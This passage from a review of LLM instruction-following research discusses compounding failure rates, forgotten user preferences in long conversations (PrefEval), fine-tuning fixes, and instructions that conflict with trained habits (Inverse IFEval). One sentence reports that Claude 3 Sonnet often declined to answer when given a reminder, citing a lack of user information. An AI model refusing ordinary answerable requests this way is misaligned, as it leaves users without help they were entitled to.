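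Instructions also differ in difficulty. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) measured how often GPT-4o followed single instructions. The model included required keywords 98% of the time, avoided forbidden ones 95%, wrote the right number of sentences 73%, got the bullet points right 88%, and always added a title. These five rates average 91%, but their product is 60%. Perfecting the other four rules would raise the product to 73%, while perfecting the number of sentences alone would raise it to 82%. The developer would therefore gain most by checking the number of sentences with software.

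Failures may not be independent: they can cluster in a few answers or spread more evenly than independence predicts. A model that ignores every instruction in 5% of its answers and follows all of them in the rest follows each instruction 95% of the time, and 95% of its answers are perfect. The IFScale results allow a rough check. If GPT-4.1 missed words independently, its accuracy with 100 words would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. The observed figure was 2.7, so the assumption is reasonable there, and the chance that a report includes all 100 words is about 1%. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 27.7% with 500 words, where independence predicts a standard deviation of 2 points. The observed figure was 40, which means that some runs went well and others failed almost completely.

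Instructions can also compete, so the chance p of following each one falls as the number of instructions n grows. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model followed 88% of instructions when given two and 66% when given ten. For ten instructions, a rate of 88% gives a 28% chance of following them all, while 66% gives less than 2%. A developer who tests rules one or two at a time will therefore overestimate how well the full prompt works.

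An LLM judge may overstate how often models follow many instructions at once. Kutomanov cites a test with ten instructions in which the success rate was 65.7% according to an LLM judge but 21.3% when checked by a program. Kutomanov also reviews a 2026 study in which almost every answer from each of five models broke at least one rule when there were 80 rules. A model could follow each rule 94% of the time and still get this result, since 0.94 to the power of 80 is less than 1%.

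### A preference stated early in a conversation

A user may state a preference once and expect the model to remember it. For example, the user says "I don't like jazz" and later asks what to do in New Orleans, where a standard answer would recommend jazz clubs. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, a benchmark of 1,000 such pairs of preferences and questions. (This is a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who tested URIAL.) Up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation separate the preference from the question.

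The standard answer to each question would probably violate the preference, so a model that ignores the preference will usually fail, even if its answers are otherwise good. An LLM judge decided whether the answer respected the preference and was still useful. In a manual check of 200 verdicts, 5% were wrong.

Without a reminder, accuracy fell from about 80% to below 30% after five unrelated turns, and was close to zero with 30 turns or more. These models had all been instruction-tuned, so this failure is different from the weak second turn of prompted base models. The next table gives scores, in per cent, for stronger models on one topic, restaurants for travellers, with and without a one-sentence reminder before the final question. The reminder told the model to consider the user's earlier preference but did not repeat it.

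| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 45 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 91 | 9 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 50 | 98 | 14 | 98 |

After ten turns, a general reminder raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by 84 points, so the model could evidently still find the preference and act on it, but didn't do so without the reminder. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped, so the model presumably could no longer find the preference. The reasoning model, o1-preview, could still use the preference after 300 turns but rarely did without the reminder.

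Reminders also caused new errors. Some answers acknowledged the user's preference and then contradicted it, and others invented a preference. Claude 3 Sonnet often declined to answer, citing a lack of information about the user. For most models, the best method was to search the conversation for the exchanges most similar to the question and add them to the prompt.

Stating more preferences made Claude 3 Sonnet follow the first one more often, even when the others concerned unrelated topics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that several preferences together draw more attention to each. This doesn't contradict the results on long lists, because the question tested only one preference, not all of them at once.

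### Fine-tuning a model to use what it was told

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 80% of the topics and tested it on the rest. They had the model answer questions with a reminder and no unrelated turns, then trained it to give the same answers without the reminder after 0, 5 or 10 unrelated turns. On the new topics, fine-tuning worked better than either reminders or searching the conversation. The version trained with 10 unrelated turns still worked well with 70.

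The model had not seen the test preferences during training, so it cannot have memorised them. It seems to have learned a general habit of applying what the user said earlier. The model itself produced the training answers, which suggests that it could already do this when prompted and needed training to do it without a prompt.

The habit may be narrower than it appears. By default, the preference came at the start of the conversation, so the model could have learned to give more weight to the first message. The preference was also relevant to every question. Adding questions where it is irrelevant would have tested whether the model applies preferences too widely. For example, a user who dislikes jazz could ask who founded bebop.

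Later studies use different tests, so it is harder to tell how much this weakness has shrunk. Kutomanov reports that in SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark of 50-turn conversations, compliance with a single constraint fell by more than 11% from the first turn to the last. This drop is far smaller than the one in PrefEval, but the models in SEQUOR had to follow the constraint throughout the conversation, so their own earlier answers could serve as examples. With several constraints at once, compliance fell by more than 38%. Replacing a constraint partway through restored compliance to its initial level, after which it declined faster.

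*Towards Natural Personalization* found that reminders still help a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Repeating the instructions is safer than a reminder when the application can store them. Kutomanov also reviews an earlier test of conversations with up to 20 turns, in which repeating all the requirements at the end raised compliance by an average of 22 points.

### Instructions that go against a trained habit

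Repeating an instruction helps when a model has lost track of it, but may not help when the model fails to follow it because it was trained to do something else. *Inverse IFEval* tests eight kinds of instruction that conflict with training, including requests for advice without lists or paragraph breaks. The best of the 2025 models it tested, o3, scored 75.7% on the English questions, and GPT-5 scored 73.7%.

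The version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering scored 54.2% overall, compared with 40.3% for the version that doesn't. The gap was larger on deliberately incorrect answers (58.4% against 21.9%) and unconventional formatting (57.9% against 21.7%). *Inverse IFEval* treats this as evidence that reasoning is important for overriding habits. However, the two versions were also trained differently, and the reasoning version did worse on code without comments, scoring 79.7% against 85.4%.

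Even strong models' scores varied greatly from one habit to another. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning scored 90.3% on deliberately incorrect answers but 47.5% on unconventional formatting, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 32.6% on incorrect answers and 71.7% on formatting. Success at reversing one habit therefore doesn't show that a model will reverse another.

More recent evidence, such as Farajidizaji and Raina's results for the largest Qwen3.5 model, suggests that plain reversals have become easier for capable models. Several IFBench constraints, such as writing each word on a new line or leaving out all spaces, also go against ordinary habits. The best 2026 models score above 80%, so they must follow at least some of these constraints, but an overall score does not show which habits still cause failures.
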